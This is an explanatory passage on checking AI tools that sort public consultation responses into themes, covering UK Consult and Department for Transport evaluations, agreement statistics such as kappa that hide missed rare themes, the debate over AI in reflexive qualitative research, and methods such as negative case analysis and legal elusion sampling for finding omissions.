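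### The Scottish evaluation

From December 2024 to February 2025, Scottish ministers consulted on regulating treatments such as lip fillers. The Scottish Government's *Regulation and licensing of non-surgical cosmetic procedures* reports responses from 2,075 individuals and 132 organisations. This was the first live consultation on which the Incubator for AI evaluated Consult.

Consult generated themes for each of six open questions. Four policy officials reviewed the themes over several rounds, and an engineer made the changes they asked for. Consult then sorted the answers into the agreed themes. Six reviewers divided the answers between them, checked the themes assigned to each answer, and corrected any they disagreed with.

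Reviewers left the themes unchanged for 60% of answers, and Consult's average F1 score was 0.76. The median review took 23 seconds. They added a theme 1,671 times and removed one 763 times, so Consult missed themes about twice as often as it assigned wrong ones. The changes were concentrated in a few themes. On the second question, one theme accounted for more than half of the removals and another for almost a third of the additions, so better descriptions of those two might have prevented many of the errors.

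These are decent results for sorting. In an earlier evaluation, two human reviewers scored 0.81 against each other. But the Scottish reviewers saw Consult's choices before making their own, which probably raised the agreement.

The results for missing themes were much worse. Consult and the reviewers could both use two leftover categories: "Other", for a relevant reason that wasn't on the list, and "No reason given".

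| Label | Times Consult used it | Times reviewers used it |
|---|---|---|
| "Other" | 47 | 793 |
| "No reason given" | 1,086 | 723 |

Reviewers added "Other" to 14% of answers, which implies a total of about 5,500 answers. In 32% of those cases, they also removed "No reason given". So Consult had recorded roughly 250 answers as giving no reason when they did give one. The 60 people in the bus consultation who had a good reason but were filed under "no reason given" are an invented example of the same error.

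A team that relied on Consult's labels would have seen "Other" on fewer than 1% of answers and could easily have concluded that the theme list was almost complete. Although a high "Other" count is a warning sign, a low count is reassuring only if people assigned the labels.

The reviewers found the gap because they read every answer. At the median of 23 seconds each, that would take about 35 hours, and the real total was probably higher because long answers pull the average above the median. The reviewers wanted to stop checking every answer once they had more confidence in the sorting. When the evaluation came out in May 2025, the UK government announced in *Government-built "Humphrey" AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time* that major consultations would soon use Consult "without officials manually reviewing every response". Officials would still review the themes and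 search the sorted responses on a dashboard. But without the full read in Scotland, the only "Other" count would have been Consult's 47.

*DSIT: Consult*, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's official record of how the tool works, acknowledges legal concerns about whether someone has properly read and considered every response. It lists the model as GPT-4o, which is now old. A newer model may be better at noticing when a response fits no theme on the list.

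### What the 793 "Other" labels mean

The figure of 793 overstates the number of answers with a missing theme. Reviewers told the Incubator that they sometimes used "Other" for a new theme, but also for negative responses, or by mistake when they had overlooked a theme already on the list. The evaluation doesn't break the figure down by reason, so the true number could be much lower.

Many of the missing themes had also been on a longer list that Consult produced before the final condensing step, which the officials saw alongside the short one. When reviewers went back to the answers they had marked "Other", they often felt that the long list had covered them. These themes were lost either when the model condensed the list or when people edited it, but the evaluation doesn't separate the two.

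The officials partly blamed their own editing and advised other departments to trust the original themes more and change them less. That advice goes too far, because some of their edits were clearly useful. For example, they split a theme covering "all protected characteristics" (the legal term for attributes such as age, disability and race) into a separate theme for each one. It would be safer to edit themes freely but be cautious about deleting them.

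### Whether stable rankings make the gaps harmless

The Incubator argues that the differences between Consult and the reviewers had a "negligible impact", because the themes came out in nearly the same order and policy depends more on the order than on exact counts. On the second question, the reviewers' corrections cut the top theme from 318 answers to 250 and raised the runner-up from 277 to 329, so the two swapped places. No theme on that question moved more than one place. Themes moved an average of 0.4 to 1.25 places, depending on the question, but four of the six questions had a theme that moved four or five places.

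This comparison can't detect a missing theme, because both rankings use the same list. If all 793 "Other" labels had been about one unlisted danger, the two rankings would still look as they do now.

The 793 labels average 132 per question. On the second question, a theme with 132 answers would have ranked fourth. The "Other" answers almost certainly covered many different subjects, so probably no single missing theme was that big. The rankings can't confirm this, so someone has to read the answers.

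Rankings also hide changes among rare themes. The smallest theme on the second question went from 6 answers to 10 after correction, an increase of two thirds, but stayed in tenth place.

The Incubator's argument works for decisions that depend on which concerns are most common. If the bus council has money for one leaflet and wants to know whether to explain fares or waiting times, a few hundred sorting errors probably won't change the answer. But the argument doesn't work when a point could change the plan even if very few people make it, such as a point about exemptions, safety risks, access for disabled people or a mistake in the proposal itself. For example, the council needs to know that some people can't book a bus, regardless of how common that complaint is.

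### Later evaluations

The Incubator later evaluated Consult on a review of the water industry and on Pathways to Work, a consultation about disability benefits. The Department for Transport has evaluated its own tool in two ways. All of these evaluations produced some evidence about missing themes, but the quality of that evidence depends on how much people read.

| Evaluation | Evidence about missing themes | What people read |
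|---|---|---|
| Consult, Scotland | Reviewers added "Other" to 14% of answers | Every answer |
| Consult, water review | Reviewers added new themes to about 12% of responses | A sample |
| Consult, Pathways to Work | Reviewers chose "None of the above" for 4.5% of answers | Up to 5,000 answers per question in the main phase |
| Department for Transport, blind test | The tool missed 25% of the themes that people had found | All 9,100 responses, without seeing the tool's themes |
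| Department for Transport, live pilots | The tool's first list lacked 10% of the final main themes | Usually a random sample for each question |

The Independent Water Commission (2025), which examined how England and Wales regulate their water companies, received 50,114 responses. According to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers' money and delivers greater government efficiency*, Consult sorted them in about two hours for £240, and experts spent 22 hours checking the results. That is 1.6 seconds per response, so the experts can only have checked a sample.

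The press release emphasises that Consult agreed with at least one of two groups of reviewers 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other only 55%. The comparison is unfair because Consult had two chances to match and each group had one. Reviewers made no changes to Consult's themes for 64% to 69% of responses, according to *Insights*, the Incubator's page of evaluations and blog posts. This is a more suitable figure and still better than 55%, but it measures how well responses were sorted into themes. The 12% in the table, from the Department for Transport's summary of the evaluation, suggests that the theme list had gaps about as large as in Scotland.

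The 22 hours don't cover all of the commission's reading, because its policy experts also read each of the long submissions from water companies, regulators and charities. But its summary of the questionnaire answers lists the top five themes. On one question, 361 people explained a priority that wasn't among the options, and the fifth theme came up in 9% of their answers, or about 32. A concern that 30 people raised could be missing from that list even if Consult had found it and counted it correctly.

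The same question shows why leftover categories are worth reading. The most common theme among those 361 answers, at 19%, was nationalisation, which the commission hadn't offered as an option.

Pathways to Work was by far the largest check of Consult's sorting. For the Department for Work and Pensions, 125 reviewers checked 87,738 answers to 17 questions. In the main phase, the Incubator for AI had one person check each of 70,738 answers. Reviewers left Consult's sorting unchanged for 73% of these answers, taking a median of 19 seconds per answer, and the F1 between Consult and the reviewers was 0.816. In a separate phase where two people checked the same answers, the F1 between them was only 0.710. Reviewers again added far more themes than they removed (19,047 against 6,498).

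They could also choose "None of the above" for an answer whose topic wasn't on the list. Consult didn't have this option, so the evaluation couldn't test whether it had become any better at noticing a missing theme. The Incubator concludes from the 4.5% rate of "None of the above" that the list wasn't missing any common themes. That seems right, but rarer ones could still be missing. The average question had about 4,160 answers, so about 187 would be "None of the above", and a missing view held by 2% of people would account for only 83 of those.

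The drop from 14% in Scotland to 4.5% may reflect a better list. This time, the policy team chose its themes from the long list, and experts gave more feedback on them after the first phase of checking. But the new label may also have discouraged reviewers from using it. Reviewers can choose "Other" alongside a listed theme, while "None of the above" seems to apply only when no listed theme fits. A reviewer who read "I love the new buses, but I haven't got a smartphone" might tick only the theme for supporters and leave the point about smartphones unrecorded.

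The Incubator also checked whether disabled people's answers were more likely to fall outside the list. The rates were almost identical, at 4.41% for people who reported a disability or health condition and 4.39% for those who didn't. This is reassuring about disabled people as a whole, but it doesn't rule out a missing theme that matters only to a smaller group, such as deaf claimants, because their answers would be a small part of the total.

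Consult had generated the themes before the consultation closed, so late responses could have raised something new. The Incubator had reviewers check 200 more answers per question after the closing date, and the F1 score was 0.849. This shows Consult could sort the final set of answers well. The evaluation doesn't report the share of late answers marked "None of the above", which would be more relevant to whether they raised new themes.

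The scores on answers from an outside campaign were less stable. Consult scored 0.46 and 0.42 against two reviewers in the first phase, then 0.86 against a single reviewer in the second. Changes to the themes or the reviewers could explain the increase, but the evaluation doesn't show which.

The Department for Transport tested its tool's theme generation directly, which makes its evaluation the most useful for this purpose. In the blind test, the tool found 57% to 85% of the human themes, depending on the question. In the live pilots on 32 questions, staff started from the tool's themes, read some responses and corrected the list. The tool's original lists already contained 90% of the 480 main themes on the final lists.

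The 90% depends on how thoroughly staff looked for missing themes. In a consultation on booking driving tests, with an average of 25,600 responses per question, the tool scored 100% because staff added nothing. But they had read only a random sample, so the score means only that they saw nothing in the sample they thought worth adding. The tool also scored 100% on a call for evidence about ports, where staff read every response, but there were only 34 per question. In the first pilot, a survey of residents of Kharkiv in Ukraine, the tool's list lacked 3 of the 13 final themes.

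The department found no consistent pattern of worse sorting for particular demographic groups. It points out that this test didn't cover theme generation, where bias is also a concern. Everyone in the test came from an online research panel, so the test probably included few people who struggle with technology.

Before the live evaluations, the Incubator tried theme generation on artificial responses written to contain known themes. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology reports that the list of themes it produced was representative, but gives no score. Artificial responses are probably too easy a test. In the experiment by Francis and colleagues that the Department for Transport cites, models found between 46% and 80% of the themes in real responses and did much better on text that a model had written.

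Officials still read every response in some smaller exercises. Staff reviewed each of the 800 responses to the UK government's *Digital Inclusion Action Plan* both by hand and with AI. *Insights* notes that writing the full report still required reading them all. The page has entries up to June 2026, but its latest Consult evaluation dates from September 2025.

Victoria University of Wellington's *Trialling large language models to summarise responses to public consultations* describes another trial, in New Zealand, that tested three models with three ministries. The findings are in a separate report.

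### How to review a theme list

Before anyone opens the model's list, the officials should write down the decisions the report has to inform and the themes they expect to see. Itad's *The Evaluators guide to generative AI* (2026) describes how its evaluators used an AI tool called CoLoop, which transcribed interviews well but oversimplified them in the analysis, so the themes couldn't be used to answer the evaluation questions. The team could recognise the problem because it had those questions to compare the themes with, and the written decisions give officials a similar check.

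The drawback of adding expected themes is that they come from people's preconceptions. The Scottish officials liked that Consult's themes came from the responses instead. But an added theme mostly just gives the model somewhere to put a response, and its count should be zero if nobody raised the subject. The count may be too high if the model infers too much from the responses. Researchers at the Department for Transport found that their tool sometimes "read too much between the lines", so someone should read a few of the responses under any theme that people added.

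The next step is to compare the long list with the short one and record whether each theme on the long list was kept, merged into a named theme, or deleted for a stated reason. One spreadsheet with a row per theme is enough. The Scottish officials had the short list, long list and examples in separate documents, with new versions after every change, and found the process exhausting. It helps to remove exact duplicates first, because the long list can have many themes. For the driving test consultation, the final lists averaged 16 main themes and 64 rare ones per question.

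A reviewer can check each merged theme by asking whether one action would satisfy everyone in it. For example, a better app wouldn't help everyone under "booking is difficult". The reviewer needs to read some of the responses to answer this.

Three examples per theme are too few. The Scottish officials started with three and asked for more, and the Incubator raised the number to ten. If "booking is difficult" contains 250 responses, including the 25 from people without a smartphone, three random examples have a 27% chance of including at least one of the 25, and ten have a 65% chance. The examples need to be random. Consult showed "representative" ones, but responses typical of a theme are the least likely to reveal that it contains something else.

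Generating themes separately for different groups can also help, and the department's tool has an option for this. If 80 of the 100 people without a smartphone oppose the bus plan, that group makes up about one in 19 of the 1,500 opponents, compared with one in 50 of all respondents. A model is more likely to list their complaint when it looks for common themes among opponents alone.

Reviewers should then try the draft list on a random sample of responses. The Incubator suggested this after the Scottish consultation, so that officials could see how the themes worked before approving them. The reviewers should label the sample without seeing the model's labels, then compare how often they and the model used the leftover categories. At the Scottish rates, people reading 120 answers would mark about 17 as "Other" and Consult would mark one. A sample of that size would have shown that the list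 had gaps and that Consult wasn't flagging them, although finding every missing theme would take more reading.

The Department for Transport has a calculator for choosing the sample size. For 5,000 responses and 15 themes, it gives a starting sample of 120, which is enough to be about 95% confident that every theme appears at least once. Staff needed an average of 160 minutes per hundred responses, so 120 would take a little over three hours. If the sample contains themes that the tool missed, staff keep reading until no new ones appear.

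The calculation assumes that every theme appears in at least 5% of responses, and the department warns that the result is sensitive to this assumption. A view held by 2% of people would appear in two or three of 120 responses on average, and the chance of it appearing in three or more is only 43%. A reader could easily dismiss one or two mentions as individual complaints. It is better to write down every unlisted reason, even those that appear only once, and decide afterwards which ones deserve a theme.

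The theme list should stay open to changes after sign-off. The Scottish officials believed they couldn't change it then and were afraid of getting the themes wrong, which made the work harder. That restriction made sense when people did all the sorting, because a new theme meant rereading every response. If a model can sort 50,000 responses in two hours for £240, the bus council can afford to add "can't book without a smartphone" the day after sign-off and sort all 5,000 of its responses again.

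## Measuring agreement between coders, and what a good score hides

Once "can't book without a smartphone" is on the theme list, the council needs to know whether the model applies it to the right responses. The usual test is intercoder agreement, which measures how consistently independent coders give the same labels to the same text. Researchers devised it for teams of people, but a model can take one coder's place. The test is worth running, but the score is easy to misread, because a model can agree with a person on 99% of responses and still miss half of those that mention a rare theme.

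### Running the test with a model as one coder

A check of the model's labels starts from the final codebook, which defines each theme and notes what it excludes. One person then labels a random sample of all the responses, including those the model filed under "other" or "no reason given". This person doesn't see the model's labels, unlike the Scottish officials who corrected labels that Consult had already assigned. If there is time, a second person should label the same sample, because two people might also disagree where the model's labels differ from the first person's.

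Each theme is best treated as a separate yes-or-no question about each response. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Thematic Coding in Medical Education Research* (2026), GPT-4o skipped some excerpts or codes when it handled many at once, so the researchers asked it about each excerpt-code pair separately. With 11 themes and 5,000 responses, the council would need 55,000 short requests.

The team should calculate a score for each theme and then go through the disagreements, some of which will turn out to be the human coder's mistake. GPT-4o applied the code "excitement" to several long excerpts where the human coders hadn't, and on a second reading the coders found that many of them did sound excited. If the discussion leads to a new definition, the team should test it on a fresh sample, because they fitted the definition to the old one.

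### Kappa, alpha and a theme that loses half its responses

Percentage agreement is almost useless for a rare theme, because two coders who hardly ever use a label will agree about nearly every response. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) ÷ (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of responses on which the coders agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance if each applied the label at random but at their actual rate. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

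Suppose a person finds a theme in 20 of 1,000 responses. The model applies the label to 10 of those 20 and to no others.

| | Model: yes | Model: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person: yes | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Person: no | 0 | 980 | 980 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The two coders agree on 990 of 1,000 responses, so the observed agreement, p_o, is 0.99. By chance, both would say yes with probability 0.02 × 0.01 and both would say no with probability 0.98 × 0.99, so the agreement expected by chance, p_e, is 0.9704.

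κ = (0.99 − 0.9704) ÷ (1 − 0.9704) ≈ 0.66

On a widely used scale by Landis and Koch, a kappa from 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" agreement, so the model could miss 11 of the 20 responses and still qualify, with a score of 0.62. Kappa also doesn't depend on which coder missed the responses, so it would still be 0.66 if the model had found 20 responses and the person only 10 of them. The team should therefore publish the four counts, or at least recall, next to kappa, because a recall of 0.5 is much harder to mistake for success.

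Krippendorff's alpha is a better choice when there are more than two coders, when some of them have labelled only part of the sample, or when the labels have an order, such as a rating of support from 1 to 5. It compares the observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance:

α = 1 − D_o ÷ D_e

In this example alpha is also 0.66, so switching measures doesn't make the lost half of the theme any more visible.

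Measuring agreement on rare themes also requires large samples. A theme present in 2% of responses might turn up only twice in a sample of 120. If the model made no false positives, kappa could then only be 0, 0.66 or 1, depending on whether the model found neither, one or both. A sample of 1,000 would contain about 20 instances, but labelling it would take about 27 hours at the Department for Transport's average pace. Even then, if the model found 10 of the 20, its true recall could be anywhere between about 30% and 70%.

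### What happens when the scores are averaged

The example could also include nine common themes, each appearing in 200 of the 1,000 responses. For each theme, the model finds 190 of those responses and wrongly adds 10 others, giving a kappa of 0.94. A team might report either the average of the ten kappas or one kappa calculated from all 10,000 decisions.

| Rare-theme responses the model finds | Kappa for the rare theme | Average of the ten kappas | Kappa for all decisions together |
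|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of 20 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 10 of 20 | 0.66 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| 0 of 20 | 0.00 | 0.84 | 0.93 |

If the model misses the rare theme completely, the pooled figure falls by about 0.01. The average falls further, to 0.84, but that still counts as "almost perfect" on the Landis and Koch scale.

The medical education study shows the same problem with real data. Three medical students analysed a one-hour focus group in which four other students discussed training software. They agreed on 49 codes, and GPT-4o then decided whether each code applied to each of 48 excerpts. Its average agreement with the human coding was 96%, but a program that never applied any code would have scored 95%, because the students who did the coding had applied a code in only 122 of the 2,352 decisions.

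Average kappa was 0.71, and the scores for individual codes ranged from 0 to 1. Sixteen of the 49 codes fell below the researchers' benchmark of 0.60, while only one fell below their benchmark of 80% agreement. GPT-4o missed 28 of the 122 human labels, including some that look easy. For example, it didn't apply "history taking" to an excerpt in which a student talked about being able to "practice that history-taking". It also tended to miss points that carried on from one excerpt into the next. Each code had only two or three human labels on average, so the individual scores are uncertain, but a reviewer can use them, unlike the average, to decide which codes to check.

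A theme that isn't in the codebook has no kappa, so it doesn't lower the average. The researchers also had GPT-4o write its own codes for the same transcript, and 21 of the 49 human codes had no counterpart among the 137 it produced. It missed most of the codes about clinical skills and about how the software differed from real clinical work. When given the human codebook, the same model had found 77% of the labels. A team that tested only how well GPT-4o applied a codebook would not have learned about the 21 missing codes.

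The study used a single transcript, an older model and three novice coders, and the researchers judged 36 of GPT-4o's other codes to be reasonable alternatives. The exact figures may not apply to a consultation, but the blind spot will, because it comes from how the score works.

### Consistency and coverage are different things

People use words like "reliability" for several comparisons. Agreement between a person and a model tests whether the model applies the listed themes as that person would. Agreement between repeated runs, or between different models, tests whether the result would change if the team ran the analysis again or switched models. Neither measures coverage, meaning how much of what people said reached the report. In the bus consultation, the system could file the same 60 people under "no reason given" on every run and be perfectly consistent.

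*Multi-LLM Thematic Analysis with Dual Reliability Metrics* (Jain, Adeyinka and colleagues, 2025) measured how consistent three models were across six runs each on the same interview, in which a therapist described combining art therapy with ketamine treatment. Average kappa between runs was 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.85 for GPT-4o and 0.84 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers then kept the themes that appeared in at least half of a model's runs.

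Gemini's list included a theme about group work and "Eco Art Therapy", which appeared in four of its six runs. Neither theme was on GPT-4o's or Claude's list. A team that had used only Claude would have seen a kappa of 0.84 and had no reason to suspect that another model would report different themes. All three models could also have missed the same theme, but the study can't show whether they did because it had no human analysis to compare them with.

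Jain and colleagues compare their scores with a typical kappa of 0.40 to 0.60 for human coders. This comparison is unfair to the humans because they are different people with different views of the text, while six runs of one model are more like one person coding the interview six times.

The kappas are also hard to reconcile with the published themes. None of Gemini's six themes appeared in every run, and three appeared in only half of the runs. Comparing each pair of runs on those six themes gives 50% agreement, which is far too low for a kappa of 0.91, so the published figure must be based on a different way of counting matches.

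Repeated runs can still help a team find omissions. Jain and colleagues drop themes that appear in fewer than half of the runs to remove spurious ones, but a real concern that 2% of people share could easily appear in only one run out of six. Someone looking for missing views should therefore read the responses behind themes that appear only once before discarding them.

Scores that compare whole lists of themes can hide omissions too. Bai and Finkelstein (2026), in *Multimodule Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration Pipeline for Large Language Model–Assisted Thematic Analysis*, tested newer models (GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro) on three sets of patient interviews and used embeddings to measure how similar the models' themes were to those of human analysts. In the set from 17 patients with lung disease, the analysts had seven themes. Given all the transcripts at once, Gemini produced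 three themes and Opus produced 12, yet their average similarity scores were 0.87 and 0.88.

Gemini could score so well with three themes because the method pairs every leftover human theme with the nearest model theme. The method therefore never counts a theme as missing and only gives it a somewhat lower similarity score. The drop is small because all the themes come from interviews about the same kind of product. In one of the paper's examples, a human theme about monitoring heart rate scored 0.75 against a model theme about learning to use the system. Bai and Finkelstein acknowledge that their method is not equivalent to measuring precision and recall.

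Another of their results is more useful for spotting omissions. Gemini produced about 10 codes whether it had one transcript or a whole set of 15 to 17. If the text grows about sixteenfold and the number of codes stays the same, the model has probably left something out, and a reviewer can notice this without a human analysis for comparison. Gemini ran without the extended thinking mode that the other two models used, which may partly explain its short lists.

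Matching themes one by one takes more work than calculating an average, but it shows what is missing. De Paoli did this for interviews about parents with traits of borderline personality disorder. GPT-4o's separate analyses of parents and practitioners had no match for two of the 11 themes from the human analysis, including the impact of trauma. A score of nine out of 11 would look respectable without showing that trauma was missing. A theme about trauma did appear when GPT-4o analysed both groups together, so the omission depended on how De Paoli had divided the data. He did the matching himself, mainly from the theme names.

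### Whether agreement is the right standard

Qualitative researchers disagree about whether to measure agreement at all. O'Connor and Joffe (2020), in *Intercoder Reliability in Qualitative Research*, acknowledge the controversy but argue that measuring agreement can make coding more systematic and easier to communicate. Halpin (2024), in *Inter-Coder Agreement in Qualitative Coding*, is more cautious, arguing that consistency within a team is useful when training a new coder, but that calculating statistics only among the people who wrote the codebook risks "the illusion of rigor". The council could reduce this risk by having someone who didn't write the theme definitions label the sample.

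The more fundamental objection comes from Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke, the psychologists whose 2006 paper made thematic analysis popular. Their paper *One size fits all?* divides thematic analysis into three schools. Coding reliability approaches fix the themes early and use agreement to show that the coding is accurate. Codebook approaches also use a structured list, but mainly to organise the work, and they don't usually treat agreement as a measure of quality. In reflexive thematic analysis, Braun and Clarke's own approach, one researcher typically develops the themes through long engagement with the text, without a codebook.

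Braun and Clarke consider agreement scores meaningless for reflexive work. The researcher's perspective produces the interpretation, so a second coder who reaches a different one hasn't exposed an error. In *Conceptual and design thinking for thematic analysis*, they write that an analysis can be weaker or stronger but not "accurate", and that a dataset does not "hold" a single analysis waiting to be found.

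That is a good argument against demanding a kappa from every qualitative study, but not against using one for a consultation that reports how many people raised each concern. A statement that 250 people find booking difficult is a claim about 250 responses that someone can check. Braun and Clarke themselves say that codebook and coding reliability approaches suit themes that summarise what people said on a topic, as most themes in a consultation report do.

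### The argument over AI in reflexive analysis

Braun and Clarke also helped write *We Reject the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Reflexive Qualitative Research* (Jowsey, Braun and colleagues, 2025), an open letter on behalf of 419 researchers in 32 countries. They argue that reflexive analysis requires a subjective human researcher who can reflect on their own position, and also object on grounds of social and environmental justice. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Qualitative Research Methods*, Couto Teixeira, Tschopp and Jobin (2025) go further and propose that generative AI is not methodologically valid for qualitative research in general.

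Several replies accept some of the concerns but reject a ban. Greenhalgh, in *Reflexive Qualitative Research and Generative AI*, shares the worries about meaning, bias and environmental harm, but wants to distinguish analysis led by AI from analysis led by people. Friese, Nguyen-Trung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Positions*, argue that complete rejection is based on a misunderstanding of current practice and could stop methods from developing. Ibrahim, Nelson and Voyer (2026), in *Should generative AI be used in reflexive qualitative research?*, point out that "generative AI" covers many different models, including ones that researchers can configure and run locally.

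*Qualitative researchers' AI rejection is based on identity, not reason* (Goh, 2026) cites agreement scores as evidence against the letter. Goh runs a company that sells AI software for qualitative research. In one of his examples, a study of 371 transcripts of classroom discussions, AI reached 96% agreement with expert analysts in identifying pupils' reasoning. Without knowing how often the experts found such reasoning, a reader can't tell whether 96% is impressive. In the medical education study, the same percentage was barely better than applying no codes at all. As a reader commented under Goh's article, agreement isn't the standard that reflexive researchers use, so even a perfect score wouldn't address their objection.

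Goh makes a stronger point with a disagreement from the same study. The AI counted a pupil's personal anecdote as evidence for an argument, and the analysts, who had dismissed it, had to reconsider what they meant by reasoning. AI used this way can prompt people to question their own interpretation, but a kappa would have counted the case only as a disagreement.

Martinez Montes and colleagues judged quality without relying on agreement. Four experts compared human and model codes without knowing which were which, using criteria based on Braun and Clarke's work, and preferred the models' codes 61% of the time. They also found that the models missed latent meanings, which are implied rather than stated. The result suggests that models can write useful codes. The letter's signatories could accept this and still object, because their complaint is that no reflexive researcher did the interpreting.

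### What "omission" means on each view

In coding reliability work, an omission is a label that should be there and isn't. The ten lost responses in the worked example are omissions, and an analyst can count them if the theme is in the codebook and the reference coding is sound. Codebook approaches often serve people who need particular information by a deadline, so leaving out something they need, as in the smartphone problem, counts as an omission even if every coder agreed to leave it out.

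Reflexive analysis has no complete list of themes to check a report against. One analyst might read the bus responses and write about trust in the council, while another writes about what it means to lose a familiar route, and neither report is incomplete for lacking the other's themes. Braun and Clarke would ask whether each analysis is rich and convincing or thin and superficial. Even by that standard, a reader could fairly call an account of how residents feel about on-demand buses thin if it left out the people who can't book one.

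## Searching for contrary cases and sampling the uncited text

Agreement scores only cover the themes on the list, so the council needs another way to find views missing from it. Reading every response would take about 130 hours, but staff have time for two smaller checks. They can look for responses that contradict the report's claims and correct any claims that are too sweeping. They can also read a random sample of the uncited responses, which can turn up subjects the report never mentions.

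### Negative case analysis

In qualitative research, negative case analysis is a deliberate search for data that contradict a finding. The researcher states a finding, looks for cases that don't fit, revises the finding to account for them, and looks again. Lincoln and Guba recommended it in *Naturalistic Inquiry* (1985), which also promoted the audit trail. They took the procedure from the psychologist Louise Kidder, who in 1981 described its aim as refining a hypothesis until it fits every known case.

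Sociologists had used a similar method, analytic induction, since the 1930s. Charles Ragin's *Analytic Induction for Social Research* (2023) explains that the researcher looks for conditions shared by every instance of an outcome. If the researcher finds even one exception, they must broaden the explanation to cover it or narrow the claim to exclude it.

In a well-known 1953 study based on interviews with 50 marijuana users, Howard Becker concluded that people become users by learning to smoke properly, then to recognise the effects, then to enjoy them. But some users hadn't gone through these steps and smoked only to look cool, so Becker narrowed his explanation to people who use marijuana for pleasure.

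A few exceptions can also change the advice that follows from a finding. McPherson and Thorne (2006) describe their own interviews with cancer patients in *Exploiting Exceptions to Enhance Interpretive Qualitative Health Research*. So many patients valued a positive attitude that the researchers were tempted to make it a standard for clinicians to encourage one. But a small group of breast cancer patients rejected any suggestion that attitude mattered, because it seemed to make them responsible for their illness. Clinicians who followed the majority finding could have seemed demeaning to these patients.

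McPherson and Thorne chose these examples to make a case for the method, so the examples don't show how often exceptions change a finding. McPherson and Thorne also looked for plausible exceptions that weren't in their data, by asking how a patient's age, culture or past experience of health care might change what the patient wanted. A transport planner could do the same by asking who would be unable to use the new buses.

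### Whether exceptions can remain

Lincoln and Guba themselves thought a standard of no exceptions might be too rigid. Ragin calls it unrealistic for many projects, because researchers usually have a fixed set of data and can't go back for more. Similarly, a council usually can't ask someone what they meant by a six-word response.

Published studies often report some exceptions. In *Social Workers' Choice Making in Supporting Nature Activities by Parents and Children*, the main analyst revised the codes until they covered almost all cases, then documented the rest. *Perceptions and Acceptability of Artemisia annua Herbal Tea for Malaria Treatment* has a separate subsection for four people who didn't fit the dominant pattern, including one who refused the tea on religious grounds. *Integrating social identity theory and family systems theory* uses counter-examples to limit its claims. For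 example, it tones down a claim about social pressure because one participant didn't "feel very pressured about anything".

Requiring a finding to have no exceptions can make a report worse, because the easiest way to remove exceptions is to make the finding vague. "Respondents expressed a range of views" fits all 5,000 bus responses but gives the planner no information. Colvin, Garside and colleagues (2018), in *Applying GRADE-CERQual to qualitative evidence synthesis findings*, warn about this in their guidance on how much confidence to place in findings from reviews of qualitative research. *Using Qualitative Evidence in Decision Making for Health and Social Interventions* adds that readers often want to know where a finding does not apply, so that they don't introduce a policy where it won't work.

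Colvin and colleagues give an example of a better revision. The finding "Women are comfortable with the process of managing medical abortion at home" was generally true but oversimplified the evidence. A more accurate version, which was still clear and left out far fewer women, said that some women felt overwhelmed, some felt comfortable and empowered, and some found it like any other minor procedure.

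A sensible standard for a consultation report is that every exception appears in the text, either in a count or in a description. "2,600 of 5,000 respondents supported the proposal" meets this standard because readers can work out that 2,400 did not.

### Searching for exceptions to "Respondents welcomed the proposal"

The reviewer should first decide what would contradict the claim. Here it would be people who opposed the plan, people who took no position, and people who supported it only on some condition. Several searches could find them:

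1. Filter the responses by position and count each group. This gives 1,500 opponents and 900 people who neither supported nor opposed the plan.
2. Search the supporters' responses for words that often introduce a condition, such as "but", "unless", "only if" and "as long as".
3. Give a model the claim and one response at a time. Ask whether the response supports the claim, contradicts it, qualifies it or has no bearing on it, and require the exact words that justify the answer.
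4. If the council asked for details such as age or area, compare the level of support between groups.

The keyword search would find the comment from the passenger who loves the idea of the new buses but doesn't have a smartphone. It would also return many irrelevant sentences, since "but" is a common word.

The model search takes 5,000 requests for one claim and 200,000 for all 40. Asking about all 40 claims at once for each response would take fewer requests, but models tend to skip items when given many, as GPT-4o did in the medical education study. It makes more sense to run the search only for claims that could affect the decision. A person should then read the responses that the model marked as contradictions, plus a few that it marked as irrelevant.

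People are better at finding evidence for their conclusions than against them, so someone who didn't write the report should do the searching. After these searches, the sentence might become:

> Just over half of respondents (2,600 of 5,000) supported the proposal, though some said they would be unable to book by smartphone. Of the rest, 1,500 opposed it and 900 took no position.

In this version, the smartphone problem gets into the report only because a supporter happened to mention it after the word "but". Most of the 100 people might have written something like "I don't have a smartphone", which a model could reasonably classify as irrelevant to whether respondents welcomed the plan.

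Opponents' reasons are easy to miss too. Suppose 80 of the 100 people who made the complaint oppose the plan. The filter counts them correctly among the 1,500 opponents, and the council can fix its sentence without reading their responses. If the council read 50 of the opponents' responses at random, it would have only about an even chance of seeing the complaint at least three times.

Every search for contrary cases starts from a claim in the report, so if no claim is about booking, nothing prompts the reviewer to search for people who can't book.

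### How lawyers estimate what they missed

Lawyers have a well-tested way to look for things that nobody thought to search for. In large US lawsuits, each side must hand over the relevant documents from a collection that can run to millions. Software predicts which documents are relevant, and people read the most promising ones. When they stop, they need to know how many relevant documents they missed.

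Lawyers use the elusion test to estimate how many relevant documents they missed. They read a random sample of the discarded documents to estimate elusion, which *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) defines as the proportion of unreviewed documents that are relevant. A sample of 2,399 documents gives a margin of error of two percentage points with 95% confidence, and the paper describes an "odd fixation" on that number in the legal industry.

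The test has a serious weakness. In ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, Douglas Forrest works through an invented case with 5 million documents. (ACEDS is an association of specialists in electronic evidence.) Reviewers marked 250,000 documents as relevant and 750,000 as irrelevant, and never read the other 4 million. A sample of 2,000 unread documents contained 40 relevant ones, or 2%, which suggests that the unread pile held 80,000. The estimated recall is therefore:

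250,000 ÷ (250,000 + 80,000) ≈ 76%

But this assumes that the reviewers made no mistakes. In Forrest's example, samples from the other two piles show that only 225,000 of the documents marked relevant really were, and that 300,000 of those marked irrelevant were relevant after all. The corrected recall is half as high:

225,000 ÷ (225,000 + 300,000 + 80,000) ≈ 37%

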